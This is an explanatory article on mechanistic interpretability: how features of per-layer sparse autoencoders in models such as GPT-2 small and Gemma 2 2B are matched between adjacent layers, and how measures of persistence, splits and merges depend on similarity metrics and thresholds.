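# How Sparse Dictionary Features Continue, Split, Merge, Vanish and Return Between Transformer Layers

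## Background: the residual stream and one dictionary per layer

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, Gemma 2 2B has 26, and larger models have more. Between layers, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers holds what the model has computed about a token. The individual numbers rarely have a meaning that a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network trained to rebuild such a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called features, and many of them are easy to label. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) lists one in GPT-2 small that is active on the word "panic" and another that is active on mentions of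 Estonia.

Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for each layer. When they compare the dictionaries of adjacent layers, they find that some features have a near copy in the other dictionary, some correspond to several narrower or broader features, and some have no counterpart. These patterns might reflect how the transformer builds up and discards information across layers. They might also result partly from how the dictionaries were trained, since two dictionaries can describe the same information differently.

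### The residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer in a way that much later work on its internals has taken over. For each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each layer then has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both read the stream and add their output to it. If $x_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, then

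$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

The old vector $x_l$ appears unchanged on the right-hand side, so a layer can only add to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, presents this sum and its main simplification, which is to leave out layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector before it enters a block.

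To see what this means for a single piece of information, suppose that the stream stores it along some direction $d$, a vector of length one. The amount stored after the layer is

$$d \cdot x_{l+1} = d \cdot x_l + d \cdot (\text{attention output}) + d \cdot (\text{MLP output}).$$

The amount along $d$ changes only if one of the two blocks writes along $d$. Elhage and colleagues state the rule that information persists until another layer actively deletes it. A block deletes, or erases, information by writing the opposite of what the stream holds, and they saw hints of this in MLP neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who introduce a large public set of SAEs in *Gemma Scope*, note that the output of any one attention or MLP block is typically only a small fraction of the stream it joins.

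As one would expect, the streams at adjacent layers are much alike. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between them (1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular) over 10 million tokens and found that it was higher in larger models. They also confirmed that the vectors get longer with depth. Because layer normalisation rescales the whole vector, a contribution that never changes makes up a shrinking share of the input to later blocks.

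The dictionaries of adjacent layers need not be near copies, even though the layers' vectors are similar. Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the vectors from all layers together, expecting a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over many tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on any one token a feature was often active at only one. Similar vectors can evidently get different descriptions, and the reason must lie partly in how an SAE produces a description.

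### How a sparse autoencoder works

The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions in it can be mutually perpendicular, but a language model plausibly keeps track of many more things than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which motivates SAEs, the model stores them along directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and the overlap is tolerable because few of them are in use on any one token. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lists the assumptions: the residual stream vector is a sum of independent parts, each part has a fixed direction and a magnitude that gives its strength, few parts are active at a time, and there are more parts than dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They point out that dictionary methods can find readable features even without superposition, so the success of SAEs does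 not establish that superposition occurs.

An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $z$ holds one number per feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector that this feature contributes when it is active. The number of features is the dictionary width. Training minimises

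$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z),$$

in which the first term punishes bad reconstruction, $S(z)$ punishes the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them.

The function $\sigma$ makes most entries of $z$ zero, and three versions of it are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It is usually paired with an L1 penalty, where $S(z)$ is the sum of the activations. This penalty also lowers the activations of features that should be active, a bias known as shrinkage. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models up to GPT-4. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With JumpReLU, $S(z)$ can be the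 number of active features.

The choice of activation function affects comparisons between layers. Under TopK, as He and colleagues observe, a feature can stay inactive merely because other features are stronger. It could therefore become inactive at the next layer even though its own input has not changed. ReLU and JumpReLU apply a threshold to each feature separately, but a small change in the residual stream vector can still move a feature across its threshold.

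Two numbers summarise the result. L0 is the average number of features active on one token. Reconstruction error is the part of the vector that the SAE fails to rebuild. Researchers often report it as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average vector. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this fraction is 20.6% for a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 81.5. Such errors can make the model much worse at predicting text. When Gao and colleagues replaced a vector inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

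### Features and model variables

So far, "feature" has meant an entry in the dictionary, which consists of a rule for when it is active and a direction that it writes. A model variable is information that the transformer itself carries or uses, for example that the current word is "evidence" or that the passage describes a trial. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both. Lieberum and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling dictionary entries "latents".

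A transformer may carry a variable for which the dictionary has no feature. The variable then ends up in the reconstruction error or spread over several features that each stand mainly for something else. A dictionary may also contain features that match nothing the transformer uses. In the extreme case that Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could rebuild every vector perfectly by holding a separate entry for each, but it would reveal no structure. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a feature stands for a model variable. Barez and colleagues also ask that raising or suppressing the feature change the model's behaviour in the way its label suggests.

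### One dictionary per layer

The loss above applies to a single vector at one place in the model, so the simplest procedure is to train on vectors from one layer. One layer is also enough for many purposes. As He and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work, the large SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet covered only the middle layer, and those for GPT-4 only a layer five-sixths of the way up. Lawson and colleagues found that training one shared SAE on all layers takes about as much compute as training a separate one for each layer. However, they had doubts about describing all layers with one common set of active features, because early layers mostly encode the token and its position while later ones encode more of the surrounding context. Crosscoders do use a common set of active features to rebuild the activations of several layers together.

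Because each layer's SAE is trained separately, feature 500 in layer 7 has no built-in relation to feature 500 in layer 8. Shuffling a trained SAE's features, by reordering the rows of $W_{enc}$, the entries of $b_{enc}$ (and any thresholds) and the columns of $W_{dec}$ in the same way, changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss. Training therefore favors no particular order, and a feature's number is an arbitrary result of the random starting weights. Even two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random weights order their features differently and learn partly different ones. Following a feature from layer 7 to layer 8 thus requires searching for its counterpart, either by comparing when features are active or by comparing their decoder directions.

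Balcells and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small that shows what such a search can turn up. Feature 24349 of layer 2 is active on the word "evidence" in court cases, in discussions of economic causes and in reports of scientific data. Two layers later, feature 8314 responds to evidence in court. With a general "evidence" feature as the starting point, these are the events that may occur between one layer and the next:

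- In *persistence*, the next layer has a near-identical feature, active on "evidence" in the same contexts.
- In a *split*, the next layer has several narrower features instead, perhaps one for evidence in court and one for evidence in science.
- In a *merge*, separate features for court evidence and scientific evidence correspond to one general "evidence" feature in the next layer.
- A *first appearance* is an "evidence" feature with no counterpart in the layer before.
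- A *disappearance* is an "evidence" feature with no counterpart in the layer after, for whatever reason.
- In *re-derivation*, the stream loses the information that the word is "evidence", and a later layer computes it again from something else, such as the surrounding text.

Names vary between papers. Balcells and colleagues call a persistent feature "passed through". *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) calls it "translated" and uses "newborn" for a feature that an attention block or MLP seems to have created.

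Re-derivation is a claim about a model variable, whereas the other five events describe the result of comparing two dictionaries. Suppose that layers 2 and 4 both have an "evidence" feature and layer 3 has none. The transformer may have dropped the information and recovered it. Equally, the information may have stayed in the stream throughout, while the layer 3 dictionary's features represented other things. We cannot tell which happened from the dictionaries alone.

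### The public dictionaries

Most studies that compare layers rely on three public sets of SAEs. Bloom (2024) released the oldest, for GPT-2 small, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, and suggested looking for redundant features in nearby layers. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models and has more than 30 million features, though Lieberum and colleagues remark that many of them probably overlap. Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B. The table lists the dictionaries for the residual stream.

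| Source | Model | Layers | Dimensions of the stream | Features per layer | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 24,576 | ReLU |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 2,304 | about 16,000 or 65,000 | JumpReLU |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | about 32,000 or 128,000 | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training |

The newer *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also supplies SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 family, as covering every layer.

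Layer numbering differs slightly between the sets of dictionaries. The GPT-2 dictionary for layer 6 reads the residual stream just before that layer's attention block and MLP, according to Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* page, whereas the Gemma and Llama dictionaries read it after the MLP. A new feature at "layer 7" therefore comes from layer 6 in GPT-2 small and from layer 7 in Gemma. The GPT-2 dictionary for layer 0 reads only the embeddings, before any attention block or MLP has changed them. This may help explain why it leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained, compared with almost 9% at layer 10.

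Bloom used the same L1 coefficient at every layer, but the vectors grow with depth, so the sparsity penalty has less effect in later layers. This is because the squared error grows with the square of a vector's length, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to the length. L0 rises from about 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, and some of that increase is probably due to the training recipe rather than any change in GPT-2 itself. Lieberum and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the activations to a common size before training. They also released several dictionaries with different L0 for each layer, so two studies of layer 12 in Gemma 2 2B may use different sets of features.

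## How features in adjacent layers are matched

To find a feature's counterpart in the next layer, a researcher needs a measure of similarity and a rule that turns the scores into pairs. There are about 600 million possible pairs between two adjacent GPT-2 small dictionaries with 24,576 features each, so both steps have to be automated. Measures that compare the SAEs' weights can disagree with measures that compare when the features are active, so the choice of measure partly determines how many features seem to persist or vanish.

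We call the feature in the earlier layer the upstream feature $i$, and a candidate partner in the next layer the downstream feature $j$. Feature $i$ has an encoder row $e_i$, a decoder direction $d_i$ and an activation $z_i(t)$ on token $t$. A prime marks the same quantities for the downstream feature, as in $d'_j$.

### Comparing weights

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between decoder directions:

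$$\cos(i,j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}.$$

This method is used because information in the residual stream stays along $d_i$ unless a block writes along that direction, so the next dictionary may well have a feature that points the same way. The calculation requires only the weights of the two SAEs and no text.

Squared error measures the distance between the same two vectors:

$$\|d_i - d'_j\|^2 = \|d_i\|^2 + \|d'_j\|^2 - 2\,d_i \cdot d'_j.$$

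When both directions have length one, the squared distance between them equals $2 - 2\cos(i,j)$, so it ranks candidates the same way cosine similarity does. The rankings can differ if the lengths vary or if the comparison also includes encoder weights and biases.

Encoder-decoder coupling relates what the upstream feature writes to what the downstream feature reads:

$$c_{ij} = e'_j \cdot d_i.$$

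An upstream feature with activation $z_i$ contributes $z_i d_i$ to the stream. If that contribution reaches the next layer unchanged, it raises the input to feature $j$ by $z_i c_{ij}$. Laptev and colleagues take the coupling $c_{ij}$ from work on transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that predict a component's output from its input. The scale of $c_{ij}$ is partly arbitrary, because doubling feature $j$'s encoder row, bias and threshold while halving its decoder direction doubles the coupling but leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The coupling also leaves out anything the attention block and the MLP do with the contribution between the layers.

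### Comparing activations

Pearson correlation asks whether two features rise and fall together over a large number of tokens:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(z_i - \mu_i)(z'_j - \mu'_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each feature's mean and standard deviation. Three other measures use only whether a feature is active. Let $n_i$ and $n_j$ be the numbers of tokens on which each feature is active, and $n_{ij}$ the number on which both are. Then

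$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_j}.$$

Sufficiency is the share of tokens activating the upstream feature that also activate the downstream feature. Necessity is the share of tokens activating the downstream feature that also activate the upstream feature. Balcells and colleagues used all four measures on GPT-2 small. Three of the measures depend on whether a feature is active or inactive. For these, they counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its maximum activation, because maximum activations vary widely between features.

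Measures of this kind need a lot of text because two sparse features are rarely active on the same token. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of feature pairs were active together on ten or fewer tokens out of 2 million. With 10 million tokens, the share fell to 86%. Balcells and colleagues chose 10 million after a run on 100 million changed the Pearson scores by only 0.00019 on average.

Counting a pair as a match also requires a threshold score. For Pearson correlation, an experimenter chose 0.95 by a kind of binary search, looking at random pairs with scores near a trial threshold, judging whether the two descriptions meant the same thing, and moving the threshold accordingly. Such a high threshold probably favors simple features. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) paired features between a transformer and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, by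 taking the highest Pearson correlation for each feature. Pairs scoring close to 1 were mostly features active on single tokens, such as prefixes, digits and punctuation marks. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such features could share a theme but activate most strongly on different examples.

The choice of text also affects how closely features appear to match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compared SAEs trained from different random starts on a very small language model of children's stories. The same dictionaries were about 2.6% further apart on stories about families than on stories about animals, by a measure that combines co-activation with how strongly each feature is active.

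Even a perfect correlation would not show that the upstream feature activates the downstream one. Balcells and colleagues tested for causation by setting an upstream feature to zero, adding the SAE's reconstruction error back so that nothing else about the vector changed, and measuring the change in the downstream feature. The average effect grew with similarity for all four measures, least clearly for Jaccard. The test can miss real causes when either of two upstream features is enough to activate a downstream feature, because removing only one of them changes nothing.

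### A worked example

Suppose an upstream feature has the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and is active on 100 tokens. The next layer's dictionary has two candidates. Candidate A has the direction $(0.96, 0.28, 0)$ and is active on 50 of those tokens and no others. Candidate B has the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and is active on 95 of those tokens and 5 others. To calculate Pearson correlations, suppose also that the text has 10,000 tokens and every activation is 0 or 1.

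| Measure | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine similarity | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Squared error (lower is closer) | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Necessity | 1.00 | 0.95 |

A is the better match by decoder direction, but B is better by co-activation. Necessity is the only activation measure on which A scores higher, because A is never active without the upstream feature and the measure is not affected by the 50 tokens where the upstream feature is active but A is not.

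A's high cosine similarity means the next dictionary still has a feature that writes almost the same vector. However, A accounts for that vector on only half of the tokens. On the other half, the direction may have disappeared from the residual stream, or another feature may represent it, as expected if the upstream feature had split.

B's high co-activation means that the next layer has a feature that detects nearly the same thing. Its low cosine similarity to the upstream feature does not show that the original information is gone. If the upstream feature contributes $(3, 0, 0)$ and the next layer's MLP writes $(0, 4, 0)$ on the same tokens, the stream then holds $(3, 4, 0)$, which points along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. A dictionary can represent this sum with the single feature B. Everything the upstream feature wrote is still in the stream, but the cosine similarity has dropped to 0.6. B could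 also stand for an unrelated variable that happens to occur on the same tokens, and co-activation alone cannot rule this out.

Disagreement can be much greater than in this example. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that, even with SAEs that reconstruct perfectly, two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together in fixed proportion. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a practical case from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, comparing snapshots of one SAE taken during training. Matched decoder directions in successive snapshots had cosine similarities between 0.984 and 1, and even the random starting directions had a matched similarity of 0.895 with the final ones. The paper reports that scores this high can occur even when the features' activation patterns are unrelated.

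Comparing the features' effects on the model's output is one way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suvorikova and colleagues derived the similarity of these effects for two dictionaries that read the same vector, assuming that the rest of the model acts on that vector linearly. It equals a co-activation score multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two features' directions after the model has transformed them. If that transformation preserved angles, A would score about 0.68 and B 0.57. Adjacent layers do not meet these conditions exactly, but A's advantage in direction can outweigh B's advantage in co-activation by this measure.

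### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced a method called SAE Match that pairs all features of two layers at once, using only weights. They start from the assumption that the two dictionaries contain much the same features in a different order. The task is then to find the permutation $\pi$, a reordering of the downstream features, that brings the two sets of weights closest together. For the decoder weights alone, the method minimises

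$$\sum_i \|d_i - d'_{\pi(i)}\|^2 = \sum_i \|d_i\|^2 + \sum_j \|d'_j\|^2 - 2\sum_i d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

Reordering the features does not change the sums of squared lengths, so the best permutation has the largest total dot product. If all directions have length one, that total is the sum of the cosine similarities. Finding the best permutation is a linear assignment problem, which standard solvers can solve without trying every permutation. The full version of SAE Match adds the squared differences between encoder rows and between biases.

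Before matching, the method rescales the weights in a step that Balagansky and colleagues call parameter folding. Residual stream vectors get longer with depth, but the decoder directions of different layers have about the same length. The growth must therefore show up in the activations: a typical feature in a later layer is active with larger values. In Gemma 2 2B the JumpReLU thresholds grow along with the vectors. Folding moves each threshold $\theta_i$ into the weights:

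$$\tilde e_i = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \tilde b_i = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \tilde d_i = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \tilde\theta_i = 1.$$

Folding doesn't change the SAE's output. An input $p$ becomes $p/\theta_i$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $p$ exceeded $\theta_i$, and the contribution $(p/\theta_i)\,\theta_i d_i$ is still $p\,d_i$. But the length of the folded direction $\tilde d_i$ is now the size of the feature's contribution when it is only just active.

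Suppose an upstream feature has threshold 10, and two downstream candidates with thresholds 11 and 40 both have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to it. Before folding, both candidates are at a squared distance of 0.2. After folding, the squared distances are 23 and 980, so the candidate with the similar threshold is much closer. Over the whole matching, the squared lengths cancel again, so the decoder part of the method maximises the sum of $\theta_i\,\theta'_{\pi(i)}\cos(i,\pi(i))$. Features with high thresholds count for more in this sum and tend to be matched with each other.

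In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky and colleagues report a lower squared error with folding than without it, but they measured the error on the folded weights, which is the quantity that folded matching minimises, so this result was almost guaranteed. Better evidence comes from a language model that compared the Neuronpedia descriptions of two matched features and rated them as different (1), possibly similar (2) or the same (3). Folding improved these ratings, with each experiment using about 1,600 of them over 100 chains of matched features through 16 layers. Laptev and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with *Mechanistic Permutability*, later found that folding had almost no effect on the permutations between layers 14 and 15. It did help when they used a permutation to carry activations over to the next layer, a task in which the change of scale matters directly.

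This kind of judge relies on automatic descriptions, which are sometimes wrong. Balcells and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of GPT-2 small that GPT-3.5 had described as names followed by a country or position. The feature actually activated on the text fragment "aur", as did its partner in layer 4, which was described correctly. The two features had a Pearson correlation of 0.998, but a judge given only the descriptions would probably have rated them as different. Agreement between descriptions is therefore stronger evidence for a match than disagreement is against one.

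Balagansky and colleagues also tested which weights the method needs, using layers 19 and 20. They scored each version by how likely matched features were to be active together. Matching on decoder weights alone did about as well as matching on both encoder and decoder weights, while matching on encoder weights alone did badly. This seems odd, because the score depends on when features are active, and the encoder determines that. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also distinguishes between the roles of the encoder and decoder, and warns that an SAE can learn a feature with the right decoder direction but an encoder row that almost never produces an activation large enough for TopK to select.

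Balagansky and colleagues left the reason for further work. One plausible reason is that an encoder row must distinguish its feature from many overlapping ones, so it depends on the other features in the dictionary and on the distribution of activations in that layer. Two rows could then differ even if they detect the same feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which looks for redundant features within one dictionary, makes a related argument that activations cluster around their mean, which pushes encoder rows toward being orthogonal to it. Encoder rows may therefore be similar more because of sparsity than because their features share a meaning.

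### One-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching

SAE Match allows each downstream feature only one partner. The alternative is nearest-neighbour matching, which gives every upstream feature its most similar downstream feature, even if another upstream feature has the same one. The rules can give different results for the same scores. Suppose that two upstream features $u_1$ and $u_2$ have these similarities to two downstream features $v_1$ and $v_2$:

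| | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| $u_2$ | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both upstream features with $v_1$ and leaves $v_2$ without a partner. One-to-one assignment maximises total similarity, so it pairs $u_1$ with $v_2$ and $u_2$ with $v_1$, for a total of 1.73, rather than $u_1$ with $v_1$ and $u_2$ with $v_2$, for a total of 1.20. This gives $u_1$ its second-best match but avoids a very poor match for $u_2$. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) uses another one-to-one rule, which repeatedly takes the most similar pair still available. Here it would pair $u_1$ with $v_1$, leaving $u_2$ and $v_2$ to be paired at a similarity of 0.30.

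Nearest-neighbour matching is also asymmetric. If the search starts from the downstream features, both $v_1$ and $v_2$ have $u_1$ as their nearest neighbour, so the apparent merge now looks like a split. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their comparison in both directions.

Evidence on how often the choice of rule matters comes mostly from a simpler setting, in which researchers compare SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the two rules gave sets of matched features with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also reports very similar averages for both rules. Where a feature had a closer neighbour than its assigned partner, that neighbour was assigned to another feature, as in the table. The rules may differ more across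 layers, where real splits and merges can leave more features competing for the same partner. Laptev and colleagues tested how well different matchings between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B could predict the layer 15 vector from layer 14 features. Nearest-neighbour matching by decoder cosine did better than any of the one-to-one matchings (permutations). Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features evidently have no single partner.

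Both rules give every upstream feature a partner, even when the best candidate is a poor match, at least if the dictionaries are equally wide. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that two features may be only weakly similar even when an assignment based on encoders and one based on decoders both pair them. Agreement means only that no other assignment scored higher overall. A pairing is therefore evidence of persistence only if the two features are highly similar.

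Unlike one-to-one matching, optimal transport can split a feature's weight among several partners. Suvorikova and colleagues weight each feature by its average squared activation and look for the most efficient way to move the weight of one dictionary onto the other. In their small story model, two features from separately trained SAEs were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only about 55% of the second's weight. The second feature was therefore much larger, which a one-to-one match would not have shown.

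### The dispute over cosine similarity

Balcells and colleagues tried decoder cosine similarity, which takes little compute, as a substitute for co-activation in GPT-2 small. They dropped it after what they call unpromising early results, for which they give no figures. They also objected in principle that the residual stream might gradually reorganise, so that the same meaning has a different direction some layers later, and that the measure takes no account of the text passing through the model. They suggested that combining cosine similarity with activation measures might work better than either alone.

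Laptev and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they found the feature with the closest decoder direction at three earlier points: the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. They checked whether these matches were active when the feature was. They drew 250 samples from each of four sources (general web pages, simple children's stories, mathematical writing and Python code), chose five random tokens per sample, and examined every feature active on those tokens in every layer.

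Laptev and colleagues sorted the features into eight groups, according to which of the three matches were active on the same token. In Gemma, the largest group was the one where no match was active. If cosine similarity tracks co-activation, then, for example, two groups that differ in whether the MLP match was active should also differ in their cosine scores for the MLP. For each layer and each source of text, they compared every pair of groups with the Mann-Whitney test, a test of whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another, and counted how often the difference was significant at $p < 0.001$.

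The results mostly fit the prediction. Attention scores differed in 100% of the tests between the group in which only the MLP match was active and the group in which both the MLP and attention matches were active. However, the groups' scores for the previous residual stream also differed in 67% of the tests and their MLP scores in 72%, although the groups did not differ in whether those matches were active. With enough data, even small differences become statistically significant, and the test does not measure how well cosine similarity predicts co-activation for a single feature. An intervention gave more direct support, because removing the closest match switched off the later feature more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest.

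This design tests only whether the feature with the highest cosine similarity is active. In the worked example, it would test candidate A but not B. It can show that features with close directions are often active together, but it provides little evidence about how many related features have directions that are not close.

Balcells and colleagues' poor results do not seem to be due to GPT-2 itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 dictionaries of different widths and found that, for pairs with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5, this similarity closely tracked activation similarity (R² = 0.87). Both dictionaries came from the same layer, so the result does not cover gradual changes between layers. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares adjacent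 layers. It tests nearest-neighbour cosine matching and SAE Match against its own method, which represents each feature by the residual stream or MLP vectors on the tokens where it is most active and measures the distance between these collections. The table gives the share of 100 sampled pairs of matched features that a language model rated as similar in meaning.

| Method | GPT-2, residual stream, layers 5 and 6 | Gemma 2 2B, MLP outputs, layers 12 and 13 |
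|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine, nearest neighbour | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| SAE Match | 55.6% | 17.2% |
| Method of Cao and colleagues | 68.2% | 58.6% |

In GPT-2's residual stream, cosine similarity did about as well as the method based on activations. It did far worse on MLP outputs, as one would expect. Successive residual streams share most of their content, so a direction can carry over from one to the next, but the outputs of two MLPs are separate contributions that need not use the same direction for the same meaning. Some of the gap on MLP outputs may also be due to the judge, which worked from captions based on the tokens that activate each feature. This favors a method that matches features by their most active tokens. Over the longer distance between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, the share fell to 20.0% for cosine similarity and 23.2% for Cao and colleagues' own method.

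The kind of dictionary could also affect the results. When Laptev and colleagues repeated their analysis with Llama Scope, cosine scores separated the groups somewhat less clearly. They suspect this is either because the model was different or because those SAEs were originally trained with TopK.

More of the disagreement probably comes from asking two different questions, whether a high cosine similarity reliably indicates that features are related and whether it finds most of the related features. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, provide evidence on both from layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They looked for cases where an upstream feature and a feature of the MLP output together predict a feature in the next layer. Then they removed the MLP feature's contribution and called the effect strong if the target feature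 changed by at least two of its standard deviations. The effect was strong in 14.5% of all 262,735 candidate cases, and in 70.2% of those where the MLP feature and the target had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

High similarity was therefore a good sign of a causal link, which agrees with Laptev and colleagues. But in 88.0% of the 38,125 strong effects, neither the upstream feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the target. A threshold of 0.4 still missed 62.1%. In Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates, a threshold of 0.7 missed 53.6% of the strong effects.

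These figures show that a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that two features are unrelated. If a study counts a feature as gone because no direction in the next dictionary is close to it, the count may include cases like candidate B, where the information is still in the stream and the next layer has added to it. It does not follow that cosine similarity misses 88% of persistent features, because the figures count causes, and a feature can help produce another without being its counterpart.

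## Features that continue almost unchanged

To measure how common persistence is, a researcher has to choose a similarity measure $s$, a threshold $\tau$ and a number of layers $k$. The persistence rate of layer $l$ is then

$$P_l(s,\tau,k) = \frac{\text{number of features } i \text{ in layer } l \text{ with } \max_j s(i,j) \ge \tau}{\text{number of features in layer } l},$$

where $j$ runs over the features of layer $l+k$. All three choices can change the result a great deal. For the step from layer 1 to layer 2 of GPT-2 small, one study implies a rate below 50% and another a rate of 84%, although both used the same public dictionaries.

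### Persistence in GPT-2 small

The lower figure comes from Balcells and colleagues, who counted a feature as passed through if at least one feature in the next layer had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 or more with it over 10 million tokens. By this standard, more than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart in the adjacent layer, and the share rose to about 80% in the later layers. They suggest that early layers may build up features that the model uses later and then drops from the residual stream.

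The features that do persist can last for many layers. One that responds to the word "panic" has a close counterpart at every step from layer 0 to layer 5, and another in layer 6:

| Layer | Feature | Correlation with its counterpart in the next layer | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21891 | 0.97 | Panic and anxiety |
| 1 | 19235 | 0.99 | Intense fear or alarm |
| 2 | 20272 | 0.99 | The word "panic" |
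| 3 | 18762 | 0.99 | Fear or distress |
| 4 | 17895 | 0.98 | Urgency or crisis |
| 5 | 21017 | 0.96 | The concept of panic |

The activations barely change from one layer to the next, but the descriptions vary. Someone who read only the descriptions might think that a feature for the word "panic" had become one for urgency by layer 4.

The first and last features in a chain can differ substantially even when every link is strong. Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations (after subtracting each list's mean), and these angles can add up. A correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, so two such links guarantee a correlation of only about 0.80 between the first and third features, and five do not guarantee a positive correlation. The five links from layer 0 to layer 5 of the "panic" chain are stronger, but they guarantee only 0.64. The true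 correlation is probably higher, because successive changes are unlikely to all be in the same direction. Persistence over $k$ layers can mean either a direct match between the two ends or a chain of $k$ matches, and the two definitions can give different rates.

Balcells and colleagues also counted similar features at other thresholds, pooling all pairs of adjacent layers. At a threshold of 1, almost no features passed through. At 0.2 or lower, many features had more than ten "counterparts" each, so a match at that level is weak evidence that two features are the same. Among the pairs they sampled, a layer 8 feature for long number sequences has a correlation of 0.82 with a layer 9 feature for phone numbers, and a layer 4 feature for technical jargon has a correlation of 0.76 with a layer 5 feature for musical instruments and genres. Both pairs would count as persistent at a threshold of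 0.75, although the layer 9 feature appears to be more specific than its partner and the descriptions in the other pair have little in common.

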